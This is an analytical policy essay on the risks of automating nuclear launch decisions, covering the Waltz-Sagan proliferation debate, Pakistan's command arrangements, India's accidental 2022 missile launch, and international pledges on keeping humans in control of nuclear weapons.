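Comparing a human launch decision with an automated one is harder, because automation changes the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch. Nobody has been able to measure that chance, and it no longer cancels out of the comparison. The tenfold difference in the opening example was an assumption, and a carefully designed semi-automatic system might be less likely to launch on a false alarm than frightened people with five minutes to decide.

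Governments could narrow the uncertainty somewhat by recording how often crews in realistic drills act on a false warning, with and without a machine's recommendation, and how often sensors and communication links fail together. Some of this information probably exists already, but NORAD has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

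## Are small arsenals easier or harder to automate safely?

Models of accidental nuclear war take most of their data from the American and Soviet systems, which controlled thousands of warheads. A state with a few dozen warheads might be safer because less can go wrong, or more dangerous because it has less money and experience and more reason to fear a first strike. This question is part of an older dispute about whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought it did, while Scott Sagan thinks it makes nuclear accidents and nuclear war more likely. They were writing about human command, but their arguments also apply to automated command.

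### Why Waltz thought a few weapons were enough

*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) sets three conditions for a deterrent force. Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack. The force must not have to fire early in response to what may be a false alarm, and it must not be prone to accidental or unauthorised use.

Waltz thought small states could meet all three. Warheads are easy to hide and move, and a state could mix ten real weapons with ten dummies so that its enemies imagine a larger number. An attacker could hardly be sure of destroying them all. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that an air strike would destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee destroying the rest.

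If Waltz is right, a small state has little need to automate launch, because an enemy only has to think that retaliation is possible to be deterred. Waltz also thought that weak states could make credible nuclear threats in defence of their own survival more easily than strong ones, because they could lose so much so quickly in a conventional war. Automation would then add little to that credibility.

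Waltz wrote that peace depends on leaders' "aversion to running catastrophic risks", and he did not assume that leaders are wise or even rational. Rulers want a country they can go on ruling, and even those with a reputation for recklessness, such as Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, backed off when their hold on power was in danger.

### Seng's case for simplicity

Jordan Seng applied this optimism to command and control in a 1997 article, *Less Is More*. He argued that a minor nuclear state needs only a few crews and communication links, so its leaders can choose trusted custodians and supervise them closely. He added that a state that protects its weapons by hiding them does not need to launch quickly, so it can avoid the complicated alert procedures that caused trouble for the superpowers.

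This argument is persuasive for accidents that begin with a single weapon. If each missile had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of launching accidentally each year, the yearly risk of an accidental launch would be about 0.01% for an arsenal of ten missiles and 1% for an arsenal of 1,000.

A small arsenal loses its safety advantage if one automatic trigger controls the whole force. If that trigger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake each year, the chance is the same whether it controls ten missiles or 1,000. The smaller force would do less damage, but it would be no less likely to start a war.

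### Why Sagan distrusts the organisations

In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book written with Waltz, Sagan (2003) accepts that leaders want to avoid nuclear war. But he argues that the military organisations handling the weapons have their own routines and interests. They often settle for the first adequate solution, and their members may hide mistakes to protect their careers.

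Sagan uses the United States as a hard test, since its military is professional and under firm civilian control. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them independently. During the later investigation, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

Organisations can also leave their weapons exposed when a rational government would protect them. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but, by Sagan's account, had no secure second-strike capability until the early 1980s. Technical problems and political turmoil contributed to the delay, as did officers who wanted more missiles but did little to protect the ones they had. In the early 1970s an American submarine found a secret Soviet naval cable partly because the Soviets had put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to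 anchor there. Similar carelessness could reveal the cables of a dead-hand system.

Sagan expects new nuclear states to have more accidents than the old ones. They have less money for safety devices, and many border their enemies, so they have only minutes to check a warning. Their leaders may pre-delegate launch authority because they fear a decapitation strike. Political unrest is another danger. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China fired a test missile carrying a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across its own territory, partly because the head of the weapons programme wanted a dramatic success to protect the programme from radicals.

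Secrecy makes these problems harder to correct. Israel, South Africa and, until 1998, India and Pakistan developed their weapons covertly, with little outside review. An automated launch system would probably be even more secret, and its few experts would have to check their own work. Sagan describes how, in 1992, a programmer at Lithuania's Ignalina civilian nuclear power station reported a virus in the computer that ran its safety systems. Investigators concluded that the programmer had planted it to earn a bonus for improving safety.

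### Normal accidents

Sagan builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* argues that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are interactively complex, which means their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily understand. They are also tightly coupled, which means each step follows quickly from the last, in a fixed order, with little time or slack to stop a fault from spreading.

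Engineers usually respond to the risk of failure by adding back-ups, but back-ups can create new ways for failures to interact. Sagan's example is the American warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If its signal stopped, Strategic Air Command could not tell a broken link from a Soviet attack. The military therefore installed sensors at the base to report a nuclear explosion, and Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead so its crew could see what had happened.

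The bomber carried thermonuclear weapons. If it had crashed and one had exploded, the sensors would have reported a nuclear explosion just as the radar went silent. Sagan found that nobody at the Pentagon or Strategic Air Command had considered this. In January 1968 a B-52 did crash near the base, but without a nuclear explosion. A dead-hand system like Perimeter checks for much the same combination of an explosion and a lost link.

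Automation can make a small force less simple. Suppose a small force has ten parts that might interact, which makes 45 possible pairs. If a launch system adds 20 sensors, links and computers, there are 435 pairs, almost ten times as many. Adding the same 20 parts to a force with 200 parts raises the number of pairs by only about a fifth, from 19,900 to 24,090. The small force is still far simpler, and most pairs are harmless, but its operators have much more to learn than before about how their system can fail.

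Automation also tightens the coupling if it replaces a person who could have paused. This matters most between neighbours, who already have little time. But some automation adds slack, such as an electronic lock or a rule that makes a machine wait an hour before transferring authority.

### Small and separated, or small and ready?

Sagan and the optimists are closer on arsenal size than they first appear. Sagan thinks the United States and Russia should become more like some new nuclear states, which have very small forces, store weapon components away from the missiles and put civilian organisations in charge of the warheads. He expects most safety problems to appear only when a state deploys fully assembled weapons.

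Waltz and Seng think a frightened state can keep its weapons at low readiness, because hidden weapons do not have to be launched quickly. Sagan instead expects military routines and fear of attack to push the state towards higher readiness.

A state that automated launch would have to mount its warheads on its missiles and keep them ready, because a machine cannot fire a warhead locked in a separate vault. This is more dangerous than storing warheads separately, the safeguard Sagan values most. The state could wait until a crisis to mount them, but its crews would then be moving warheads and switching on a rarely used system when they were under the most pressure. Automating warning is different, since a state can improve its sensors while keeping its warheads in storage.

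### Pakistan and its field commanders

Pakistan's National Command Authority, announced in 2000, decides nuclear policy and use. The prime minister now chairs it, and its members are senior ministers and military chiefs. The Strategic Plans Division, a military-run secretariat, has managed the arsenal day to day. Officials describe control as centralised and say that codes and rules requiring more than one person guard against misuse. Outside analysts have generally believed that Pakistan stores many of its warheads separately from their missiles in peacetime.

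Much of the debate concerns Nasr, a Pakistani missile with a range of about 60 kilometres. Pakistan first tested it in 2011 and intends it to deter an Indian armoured invasion. It would have to be near the front, where Indian troops might overrun it or cut its communications. Critics infer that field commanders would need the ability to fire it early in a war. Pakistani officials say that the central authority would keep control.

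Both sides may be partly right, because the legal authority to use nuclear weapons differs from the physical ability to use them. In *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3*, Narang argues that every nuclear state eventually gives someone else the ability to use its weapons, whatever it says about authority, and that the question is when. Locks on the warheads help, but even modern ones only delay unauthorised use (Narang 2020).

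A state in Pakistan's position could normally keep its weapons under central control and hand usable ones to officers early in a crisis. But India might mistake the preparations for an attack. The handover would also give officers more influence over nuclear decisions just as politicians were trying to calm the crisis.

Pakistan could give officers at the front locked missiles and have software automatically release the codes if its National Command Authority was destroyed. While the authority was intact, officers could fire only by bypassing the locks. But a broken link or a false sensor reading might release the codes to every unit at once. No public evidence shows that Pakistan has built such a system.

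Sagan's distinction between leaders and organisations is also less clear in Pakistan. When Sagan wrote, the military had directly governed the country for more than half its history. The officers who would judge whether an automated system was safe might therefore be the same people who wanted it, with few civilians able to overrule them.

### The missile India fired by mistake

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos, a conventional cruise missile, into Pakistan. According to the Pakistani military, it flew for about seven minutes, less than four of them in Pakistani airspace, and came down near the town of Mian Channu, 124 kilometres from the border. It killed nobody. Two days later India acknowledged the launch and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

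The Indian Air Force announced in August 2022 that its inquiry had instead found that three officers departed from standard operating procedures, and the government dismissed them. In a later court case, the air force reportedly said that connectors needed for a combat launch had still been attached to the missiles. One of the dismissed officers argued that he had been trained only for maintenance.

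The accident supports Sagan's view that an organisation can launch a missile its leaders never meant to fire. It is not evidence that automated launch is unreliable, because the error was reportedly human, and a simple electronic interlock that blocked firing during inspections might have prevented it. Sagan also warns that organisations tend to blame junior staff, because this protects their superiors and costs less than changing procedures. India has not published the full inquiry, so outsiders can't tell whether that happened here.

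Optimists can point out that Pakistan did not retaliate. It was peacetime, and only one missile had crossed the border, causing no large explosion. A dead-hand system that waited for a nuclear explosion would not have fired either. But a system that treated any fast missile from India as an attack would have had only minutes to decide, and Pakistan complained that India had not promptly reported the accident. During the fighting of May 2025, when Indian missiles were hitting Pakistani air bases, officers might also have found the same flight much harder to dismiss.

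Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, argues that Waltz's and Sagan's theories can both be right. Leaders usually behave as Waltz expects, and failures like those Sagan describes account for the exceptions. Knopf quotes Feaver's remark that a theory that correctly predicted peace 99.5% of the time would be a triumph for social science, but the remaining 0.5% would still be serious. If 0.5% were the chance of a nuclear war in each crisis, the chance of at least one in 100 crises would be about 39%.

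### Which optimist premises does automation weaken?

| Premise | If a person makes the final decision | If launch is fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| A few hidden weapons deter | Unchanged | Unchanged, which makes the machine less necessary |
| Small forces are simple to control | Strongest while warheads are in storage | Weaker, because the missiles must be ready and the system has more parts |
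| Leaders avoid catastrophic risks | Applies at the moment of launch | Applies only when they build the system and switch it on |
| Subordinates may refuse a disastrous order | Still possible | Nobody is left to refuse |
| Enemies avoid cornering a nuclear state | Unchanged | Perhaps stronger, if they know what would set the system off |

Full automation weakens Waltz's argument about caution the most. Waltz expects leaders facing a nuclear decision to hold back because they fear what they could lose, but a computer doesn't have that fear.

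An optimist could plausibly reply that careful leaders would never build such a machine, or would switch it on only in an extreme emergency. By most accounts, the Soviet Union rejected a fully automatic trigger. But if Surikov, one of its designers, is right that the military blocked it, the caution came from a military organisation, which does not fit well with either Waltz's trust in leaders or Sagan's distrust of armed forces. A leader who decides in advance also lacks information that might have changed the decision on the day.

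Fully automatic launch would also remove another safeguard in Waltz's account, the people who carry out orders, because their obedience would be unnecessary once the system was on. Waltz notes that Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early in 1945 and nobody responded, and he asks how many generals would obey a madman's order to start a nuclear war.

A semi-automatic system still relies on a human decision, but the person making it may have less reason for caution than the leaders Waltz describes, who hold back because they want to keep a country to rule. An officer in a bunker who believes the capital has been destroyed may think there is little left to save.

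## What can stronger powers do to reduce the incentive?

Stronger powers can make an attack seem less likely, help a weaker state find a safer way to protect its ability to retaliate, or penalize it for automating. The first two reduce what the weaker state would gain from automating. In the earlier example, if reassurance halved the insecure state's yearly risk of attack both with and without automation, the highest accident risk it should tolerate would fall from 1% to 0.5%.

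### Promises and the removal of missiles

A government planning an attack has as much reason to promise peace as one that isn't, so a frightened leader can learn little from a promise alone. Giving up the weapons the leader fears is more convincing. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Pershing IIs that Soviet leaders thought could reach Moscow. The Soviets destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the Americans about 850.

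Perimeter stayed in service anyway. The Soviets had some reason to keep it, since American submarines could still threaten Moscow, and an existing system is also cheap to maintain. Reassurance may therefore work better before a state builds a dead hand than afterwards.

Promises have had little visible effect on North Korea. In September 2005 the United States declared that it had no intention of attacking or invading the country, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon about a year later. In August 2025 South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said his government respected the North's political system and would not try to absorb the country. Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo Jong, dismissed Lee's overtures within days.

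### Should the allies threaten to end Kim's regime?

American policy relies on frightening Kim. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review warned that a North Korean nuclear attack on the United States or its allies would "result in the end of that regime". The argument for this threat is that Kim probably values his own survival more than his people's lives. The threat may also be more credible than one to kill millions of North Korean civilians, and it reassures South Koreans, most of whom tell pollsters that their country should have its own nuclear weapons.

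Kim can avoid this punishment by not using nuclear weapons. Schelling pointed out that a threat deters only if the other side expects to be spared when it complies. South Korea's Kill Chain plan for pre-emptive strikes gives Kim less reason to expect this. In 2017 South Korea also announced a special forces brigade, which newspapers called a "decapitation unit", to attack the North's leadership.

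The allies could keep threatening to end the regime if it launches a nuclear attack, but stop advertising plans to kill Kim in other circumstances. They would lose a way of intimidating him after smaller attacks, such as the North's shelling of a South Korean island in 2010. Kim also might not believe the change, because the allies would still have the missiles and commandos, and he has seen what happened to Khamenei.

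Restraint towards leaders would also leave Kim's weapons under threat. If South Korea stopped targeting his bunkers but kept its plans to destroy his launchers, he would have less need for a dead hand but about as much reason as before to launch on warning. This might still be an improvement, since North Korea's automatic-launch clause concerns attacks on its command system.

### Does reassurance reward proliferation?

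Khamenei's death already gives governments without nuclear weapons a reason to want them, and a promise of safety for Kim would give them another.

But Kim's weapons probably give him most of this protection already, so a promise would add little to the reward. The allies could limit the reward further by offering restraint in return for restraint, without recognising North Korea as a legitimate nuclear power or lifting sanctions. They could also make similar promises to states without nuclear weapons, although Ukraine's experience has made such promises less valuable. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, but seized Crimea 20 years later.

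The objection is strongest against public guarantees and weakest against changes in military planning. South Korea could leave certain bunkers off its target list without announcing it publicly, though Kim would have to learn of the decision somehow for it to calm him.

### Keeping strikes away from nuclear command

A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan is a partial precedent for putting targets off limits. The two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and stores of nuclear material, but does not mention command centres.

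Extending it to command centres would mean telling the enemy where they are. A state could instead declare a wider zone. A zone with a radius of ten kilometres would cover about 314 square kilometres, which might be enough to hide a bunker. But the enemy would have to spare everything else in the zone too. Pakistan's army headquarters is in Rawalpindi, near its nuclear command centres, and India would be reluctant to spare it during a war. A state could also move ordinary headquarters into its zone to protect them.

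Both sides would gain more from such a rule if they first separated their nuclear and conventional communications. Separating them is expensive for a poor state, and it doesn't deal with cyber operations, because an intruder who promises only to observe a network can't prove that it will do nothing more.

### Hotlines and accepting that a rival can retaliate

A hotline costs very little and lets a government explain an accident before the other side's officers or machines react to it. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after official messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In May 2025 Indian and Pakistani officers arranged a ceasefire over a telephone line between their armies.

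A hotline works only if somebody answers and believes the caller. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's calls in April 2023. The line should end at a staffed command post rather than with a leader who may be in hiding.

A stronger power can go further and stop trying to take away its rival's ability to retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in part with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which kept missile defences so small that neither could hope to block a large retaliation. The drawback was giving up a defence that might have stopped a few missiles launched by accident.

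American policy has since moved away from this. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and in 2025 Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole country. American allies have reason to dislike Washington openly accepting a rival's deterrent. If North Korea can certainly hit American cities, South Koreans may doubt that Washington would fight for Seoul, and Kim may feel safer about starting a conventional attack.

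### Launch notices and a centre that never opened

States can prevent some false alarms without new technology by announcing missile tests in advance. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of tests of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. Neither agreement would cover a cruise missile like the BrahMos that India fired by mistake in 2022. Notice also helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar, and it apparently didn't before the Norwegian launch of 1995.

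Sharing live warning data is more ambitious. For a few weeks around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers sat together at an air force base in Colorado in case computers mishandled the change of date. They watched American data on real launches, including short-range missiles that Russia fired into Chechnya. In June 2000 Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow. The two governments then argued over taxes and legal liability, relations worsened, and the centre never opened.

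Such a centre is most useful for identifying harmless events. If a Russian radar detects a scientific rocket, an American officer in the same room can confirm what it is. But if Russia suspects an American first strike, American data showing no launch would do little to reassure it, because Russia would expect an attacker to provide the same data. Data from a third country's satellites would be more convincing, if a country trusted by both sides had them.

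Helping a state improve its early warning system may also encourage the state to rely on it. Podvig argued in 2006 that repairing Russia's early warning system could increase the danger of an accidental launch, partly because Russian officers had learned to distrust the old one. The same concern applies to any state with vulnerable missiles. Better data could reduce false alarms but also persuade the state that launch on warning is practical.

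### American help for Pakistan's arsenal

The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million since 2001 to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. The money paid for training and for equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. Washington considered sharing the electronic locks it puts on its own warheads but decided against it.

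Some American officials feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about US weapons, a worry that had also stopped the Clinton administration from sharing them with China. Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling the warheads. The locks also raised a legal problem, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers make nuclear weapons. Supplying guards and detectors is easier to reconcile with that rule than supplying parts for a warhead.

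Safety devices could also encourage governments to keep more weapons ready for use. Suppose each assembled weapon without a lock has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of unauthorised use, and a lock cuts this to 1 in 100,000. If the government then feels safe enough to keep 20 weapons assembled instead of two, the total risk stays at about 1 in 5,000 a year. Locks can make it seem reasonable to send weapons like Nasr to the front, too.

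A supplier could make its help conditional on the recipient keeping its warheads in storage, but the condition would be hard to enforce after the supplier had handed over the equipment. Sharing general ideas is less risky. A design rule such as "losing contact must never count as evidence of a nuclear attack" reveals nothing about anyone's warheads, and it would make a dead-hand system safer if a state insisted on having one.

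### What nuclear-armed states have promised

In a paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to maintaining human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision itself. That was a political understanding, and Biden left office two months later.

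Mexico then proposed a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records a first vote of 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted it as Resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it.

| State | Main public position on who decides | Vote on Resolution 80/23 |
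|---|---|---|
| United States | Human control of all critical actions (2022), and of the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Against |
| Britain | Joint 2022 pledge, and a separate promise of "human political control" at all times | Against |
| France | Joint 2022 pledge | Against |
| China | Human control of the decision (2024) | Abstained |
| Russia | The president decides, under its 2024 doctrine | Against |
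| India | Only civilian political leaders can authorise retaliation, under its 2003 doctrine | Abstained |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority decides | Abstained |
| Israel | No pledge, and no acknowledgement that it has nuclear weapons | Against |
| North Korea | No pledge, and the 2022 law calls for automatic retaliation | Against |

A state could vote against the resolution and still oppose automatic launch. According to the United Nations, the resolution's first paragraph demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, which is close to what three of its opponents had already promised. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, explain that the United States, Britain and France objected because the text left out AI's possible benefits. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves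 first, and China's reasons were similar. Pakistan complained that the text ignored both AI risks outside nuclear command and differences in how states run and disclose their systems.

Washington also objected more broadly to international rules. The US delegation said a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States is therefore unlikely to support a binding treaty for now, even on a point that is already American policy.

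By December 2026 the nuclear powers had not moved much closer to an agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. Luna (2026) reports in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* that Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was still promoting the idea that AI must never decide on the use of weapons of mass destruction. On 4 December the 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Perera (2026) notes in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference had failed in May.

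### What "human control" leaves open

Su and colleagues find broad agreement that people should stay in control of nuclear decisions, but no agreement on which actions this covers. Some governments may mean that a person must approve each launch, while others may mean that a person can interrupt a machine that is already acting. They also report that in China "nuclear command" refers mainly to software and technical systems, while the American definition includes planning and decision-making as well.

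Perimeter would satisfy most versions of the pledge if officers in the bunker make the final decision. A leader who switched on a fully automatic system could claim that doing so was the human decision, and Kim could say the same about a standing order that his officers carry out after his death. A human would also still make the decision if an AI model gave a president a false warning of an attack. The joint 2022 pledge covers this last case better than the US–Chinese understanding does, because it includes the actions that inform a decision.

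A more useful pledge would allow a launch only if a person decided to fire after the alleged attack and had the authority and enough time to refuse. This would rule out automatic launch without banning every dead-hand system. The person would still depend on what the sensors and software reported, and a short attack might leave too little time to decide.

Even a vague promise can give officials who oppose automation something to cite, and can make it awkward for a leader to announce an automatic system later. That awkwardness would matter most for a state that wants to use the system to coerce its enemies. A state that wants a secret backup could have one without publicly withdrawing its promise.

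### Why nobody can easily check

Even if a state let inspectors examine its launch software, they would have to find it. Suppose a treaty covers 100 sites and inspectors visit ten at random. If the state has hidden extra missiles at 20 of the sites, the inspectors have about a 90% chance of visiting at least one of those 20. If it has hidden the software in a bunker at one site, they have a 10% chance of visiting that site, and they might not recognise the software when they get there.

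Storing warheads apart from their missiles rules out automatic launch and may be easier to verify. In a 2017 report for a UN research institute, Podvig and Javier Serrat proposed moving shorter-range nuclear weapons in Europe into central storage and checking that the bases no longer held any. Checking that a vault is empty reveals much less than examining command software or a warhead.

A worried government could still bring the warheads out in a crisis. Storage sites are also attractive targets for a counterforce strike. A state with a few known vaults might therefore refuse to keep its warheads in storage, unless it had submarines or trusted that it could disperse the warheads in time.

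States that reject inspections could still publish their rules for nuclear use, as the UN resolution urges, and discuss them with each other. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear powers identify which features of AI systems they find most destabilising and agree on standards for safety and testing. Such talks could correct honest misunderstandings, for example over whether a system called "automatic" fires missiles or only transmits an order, but they would not expose a state determined to lie.

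### Bans, sanctions and forces that can wait

A binding ban would at least set a clear rule, and governments that say they have no intention of automating launch would give up little by accepting it. Talks on conventional autonomous weapons show how difficult the negotiation might be. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. CNA (2026), under the same headline, reports that opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the agreement and left open whether the rules would be legally binding. A nuclear ban would be much narrower, but it would be harder to verify and would involve states with more to hide.

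Governments could also declare in advance which sanctions they would impose on a state that deployed automatic launch. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998, but lifted most of the penalties by late 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Automatic launch software would also be harder to detect than nuclear tests, which shake the ground, so the threat of sanctions might mostly lead governments to keep quiet about automating. North Korea is already under so many sanctions that more would add little, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored UN sanctions on the country.

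States threatened by an automatic system could instead strengthen their own second-strike forces. If they are sure they can retaliate later, they don't have to attack the system first or answer an ambiguous alarm within minutes. The automating state would also have a stronger reason to avoid a mistaken launch, because retaliation would be more certain. Britain and France already keep missile submarines at sea to ensure they can retaliate.

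The submarines should stay far from the other side's coast, though, to avoid increasing its fear of a surprise attack. This option changes little for Russia and North Korea, because American submarines could already retaliate against either.

### What would suit Russia, North Korea and Pakistan

Russia has the most to gain from launch notices and shared warning, since it has enough satellites and radars to use them. Limits on missiles stationed within a few minutes' flight of Moscow would address the fear of decapitation more directly. Russia could also pledge that an officer will always make Perimeter's final decision, which would require no change to the system if the more likely account of it is right. A rule against armed Poseidon patrols would also help, and foreign navies might notice some violations. None of this is likely while the war in Ukraine continues, except perhaps the launch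 notices, which both sides need for their own safety.

The allies could start by talking less about killing Kim and by seeking a military hotline that North Korea will answer. They could also ask Pyongyang to explain what would count as placing its command system "in danger". Kim may prefer to leave this vague, but it would help if he said, even privately, that a person must confirm the attack. Giving him warhead locks would be politically impossible in Washington and might make his weapons easier to disperse. Better warning data from his main enemy would be of little use to him in a crisis, when he would need it most.

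Pakistan is the most promising case, because it already has working agreements with India and has accepted American help. The two countries could extend their existing notification rules to cover cruise missiles and accidental launches of conventional missiles, and agree not to strike near nuclear command centres. In return, Pakistan could keep more of its warheads in storage. Indian leaders would object that the deal protects a neighbour they accuse of sponsoring militant attacks, and that limits on deep strikes would remove one of their ways to respond. Pakistan would give up some of the readiness it relies on against a stronger army. A rule about missile accidents would require smaller concessions from both sides, and India's accidental launch of a missile into Pakistan in 2022 gave both a reason to want one.
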